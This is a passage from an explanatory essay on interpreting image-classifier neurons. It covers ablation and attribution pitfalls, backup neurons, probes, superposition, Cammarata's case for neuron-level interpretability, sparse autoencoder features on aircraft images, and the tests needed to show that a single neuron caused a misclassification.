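If ablating a neuron turns a correct classification into an error, the correct label depended on that neuron. This doesn't show that the neuron is responsible for any mistake the intact network makes. A high attribution score doesn't show this either, because even the highest-scoring neuron in a layer can contribute less than the margin between the wrong label and the correct one.

Holding neurons fixed can also rule out possible causes. Singh and Krishna restored their 64 neurons while holding the 36 speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. The recovery evidently didn't depend much on changes in the selective neurons. But holding neurons fixed only stops them from changing, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could do without them.

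### Backup neurons and misleading averages

A neuron can look unimportant because another carries the same information and either one is enough. A less obvious kind of backup is inactive until another neuron is removed. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3, and neuron B, in a later layer, outputs max(0, 2 − A). Both activations add to the label's margin, and other neurons subtract 1.5 from it. Normally B is at zero, so the margin is 1.5. If a researcher removes A, B rises to 2, so the margin falls by only 1 and the label stays the same. If the researcher removes A and also holds B at zero, the margin falls by 3 and the label changes.

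Attribution methods also give this neuron different scores. Gradient times activation gives A a score of 3, because B doesn't respond to small changes in A. Conductance gives it a score of 1 if A rises from zero as the image fades in, because B falls as A rises through the first part of its range. Both scores are correct, since 3 is what A contributes in the intact network and 1 is what the network loses without it.

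This kind of backup has to be in a later layer, so a neuron in the penultimate layer can't have one, though other neurons in that layer can still duplicate it. Real networks seem to compensate, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found in CLIP.

Averages over a dataset can also hide a neuron's importance on particular images. If one neuron's Δ is 0.1 on one image in a hundred and 50 on the rest, and a second neuron's Δ is always 10, the second looks far more sensitive because its average is 10 and the first's is about 49.5. But on one image in a hundred, the first neuron needs only a hundredth of the push that the second needs. A neuron's average rank is therefore weak evidence about why the network mislabelled a particular photograph. It is just as risky to infer a neuron's overall importance from one photograph, since a neuron that decided that photograph's label may hardly matter on the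 next.

### Information that the network may not use

Researchers often look for important neurons with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a class from a group of neurons' activations. If the probe succeeds, those neurons contain information about the class, but the network may not use it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) used ablation to test whether networks use this information in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet.

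For each class, they sorted a layer's neurons by selectivity (the average activation on that class minus the average on others) and by average activation on all images, which gave a grid of 16 equal-sized groups. They trained a probe on each group, then set all the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and 8 in each of the other networks.

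The probes worked well both on groups that responded more to the class in question and on groups that responded more to other classes. But in ablation, removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage in all four networks, and few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16. The damage varied a lot between classes. Removing the worst group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the ranking of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while no group in any layer lowered "junco", a small bird, by more than 60.

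Part of the mismatch comes from zero ablation itself. A neuron that is silent on bookcases and active on everything else is useful to a probe, because its silence indicates a bookcase. But setting it to zero on a picture of a bookcase changes nothing, since it is already zero. Zeroing also changes very active neurons more than quiet ones, so activity would predict damage even if the network used all the neurons equally. Repeating the experiment with average or resampled values instead of zeros would show how much of the pattern remains.

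Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't identify the neurons a label depends on. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because a sixteenth of AlexNet's penultimate layer is 256 neurons. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier single-neuron studies found only weak links between selectivity and damage because they did not account for how active the neurons were. This is plausible because averaging over quiet and active neurons would mix weak effects with strong ones.

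### Single neurons and random combinations

All these tests assume that a single neuron is a sensible thing to remove. Szegedy and colleagues questioned this in 2013, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. In a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, they compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random weighted combinations of neurons in the same layer. The top images for a random combination had as much in common as those for a single neuron. For one random combination in the digit network, the top images were 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information is in the layer's activations as a whole and that individual neurons have no special status.

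The comparison has two weaknesses. It relies on judging a few example images by eye. Late layers also give similar images similar activations, so the images that lie furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. Top images that look alike are therefore weak evidence that a direction matters, whether or not it belongs to a neuron.

Later measurements favoured neurons. Zhou and colleagues cite the Network Dissection study, which found that single neurons matched labelled visual concepts more closely than random directions did. Their own rotation experiment, described earlier, found that removing a real neuron hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is a direction of length 1, removing that direction gives

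$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing neuron i is the special case in which v is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. The result held in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18. Neurons also mattered very slightly more to overall accuracy.

The size of the removal can't explain this. Rotation doesn't change the total squared activation, so removing a neuron takes away the same share of it, on average, as removing a random direction. But a neuron's share is concentrated on the images that activate it, while a random direction's share is spread across nearly all images. ReLU is a likely reason, because it acts on each neuron separately and sets many of them to exactly zero. A vision transformer applies no such step to the numbers that feed its logits, so there is less reason to expect those numbers to be special.

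How specialised neurons are also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, switching off half of that layer's neurons at each step. Removing one of these neurons after training then did far less damage to any single class, and many fewer of them matched a visual concept. Removing a neuron from the layer before did more damage than it had without the extra dropout, as if some of the specialisation had moved there. Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

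Random directions are also a weak baseline. The experiment shows that neurons do better than arbitrary combinations of neurons, but some well-chosen combinations could do better still.

### The superposition account

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which features are overlapping directions and can outnumber the neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. Gorton and Lewis used superposition to explain adversarial examples.

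With two neurons, five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart, so each overlaps with its neighbours by cos 72°, or 0.31, which is enough to cause frequent confusion. With 512 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√512, or 0.04. Such small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

Under this account, a polysemantic neuron is one that several feature directions share. Suppose a feature for cars has a strength of 0.6 on neuron 1 and 0.8 on neuron 2, and one for dogs has 0.6 on neuron 1 and 0.8 on neuron 3. A later layer reads each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's strengths and adding the products. A photograph of a dog gives a reading of 1 for dogs and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for cars. Removing neuron 1 lowers the car reading to 0 but also lowers the dog reading to 0.64. Ablating a neuron therefore weakens every feature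 that uses it, and ablating one feature would mean changing several neurons.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the best-known evidence for superposition in vision models was a mistake. His argument carries some weight because he helped produce that evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that the connections of a car feature in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit they published, and he knows of no other.

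Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

Cammarata accepts that InceptionV1's late layers are hard to interpret but blames the architecture and weak tools. With architectural improvements like those in later networks, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that smaller networks pack unrelated things into one neuron.

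The size comparison is the most useful part of the argument, because the two accounts predict different things when neurons are scarce. The 99% figure is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as easily interpretable, and people can usually find a theme in a neuron's top images, as the random combinations of 2013 showed. Even a clear theme doesn't establish that the neuron affects the label mainly through it. A network could also have interpretable neurons and still represent other features in combinations of them.

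The result also doesn't necessarily apply to the networks in the founding ablation experiments, which used older architectures. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, its deep layers were still messy, although the neurons he followed that were hardest to interpret seemed to have started responding to related features rather than arbitrary ones.

Published replies have mostly concerned language models or the field in general. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports measurements on 23 language models but no image classifiers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) partly agrees with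 Cammarata. She expects superposition in the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, but not in its neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. No published reply seems to have retested the InceptionV1 results.

Studies of language models offer evidence on both sides. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

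### Sparse autoencoder features as the alternative

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find those combinations. One way is to use sparse autoencoders, as Gorton and Lewis did to count features under attack. Sparse autoencoders also let a researcher remove one feature instead of one neuron.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The network classified 92.2% of test images correctly. The autoencoder converted the activations of the 768 neurons in the last stage into 8,192 features, which accounted for 99.8% of the variance in those activations. Sharma chose eight features that looked meaningful, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. Even these didn't always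 respond to just one part of the aircraft. The landing-gear feature, for instance, sometimes responded to engines.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and tried two kinds of removal. One was to blur the patch in the photograph, either alone or with the patches around it. The other was to set the feature to zero inside the network, either at the patch's position or at all 49 positions in the map.

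| Intervention | Fall in margin | Fall in margin, random control | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.62 | 0.11 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.91 | 1.11 | 22.0% |
| Remove the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% |

The features pointed to parts of the photograph that mattered, but removing a feature did not change the label in any of the 400 cases. The largest effect, a drop of just 0.35 in the margin, came from a feature found only on Boeing 747s. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a label is spread over several features and positions.

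That seems right for these eight, though the test design made a changed label unlikely. The network averages the 49 positions before it calculates the logits, so a removal at one position can have only a small effect. Each feature was also tested on the images where it was strongest, and the network may have recognised many of these aircraft by a wide margin. The control for feature removal is also weak, because most features in a sparse code are zero on any given image and removing a random one usually changes nothing. Removing a random active feature would be a fairer comparison.

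Sharma didn't remove single neurons from the same layer, so the results can't show whether features or neurons are the better unit. They do show that switching from neurons to features doesn't guarantee a single cause for the label. A feature can match something visible in the photograph and still be one of many contributors.

### What would support a claim about one neuron

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog "car", and setting one neuron to the activation it had on a similar, correctly labelled photograph changes the label to "dog". The error then depended on that neuron's activation. The test doesn't assume that the neuron represents anything, so this conclusion holds whichever account of features is correct, although the accounts differ over what the neuron was doing.

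If Cammarata is right, the neuron probably responded to something that dogs and cars share, such as a V shape, and a researcher should be able to find it in the photograph. If the network uses superposition, the photograph may contain nothing car-like. The neuron may have been active because it helps represent the dog feature, and may have contributed to "car" only as a side effect. If the evidence is spread over many features, as in Sharma's aircraft, the neuron probably determined the label only because the margin was narrow, and many other neurons would have passed the same test.

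Different claims therefore need different evidence.

| Claim | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The neuron can cause an error | Push it to an activation that real images produce, and check that the label changes |
| The error needed the neuron | Return it to its original activation in the mislabelled image, and check that the correct label comes back |
| The neuron was sufficient | Give it its new activation in the original image, and check that the error appears |
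| The neuron caused the error by responding to a V shape | Remove the V shape from the photograph and check that the label is corrected, then repeat with the neuron held at its activation from the mislabelled image and check that the error returns |

Mu and Andreas's igloo edit changed the photograph without holding the neuron's activation fixed, so it would need a version of the last test. A few further checks would make a positive result in any row much more convincing.

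- Use several replacement values. If a neuron matters only when fixed at zero, the zero may be the problem.
- Make changes of the same size to other neurons and to random directions in the layer. If many of them also change the label, the neuron isn't special.
- Repeat removal tests with later neurons held at their normal activations, and test likely duplicates together, so that backups don't hide an effect.
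- Report the margin before and after each change, and not only the label, because a neuron that narrowly tips a close decision is a different finding from one that overturns a confident one.
- To claim that the neuron causes a whole class of errors, choose it using one set of images and test it on another.
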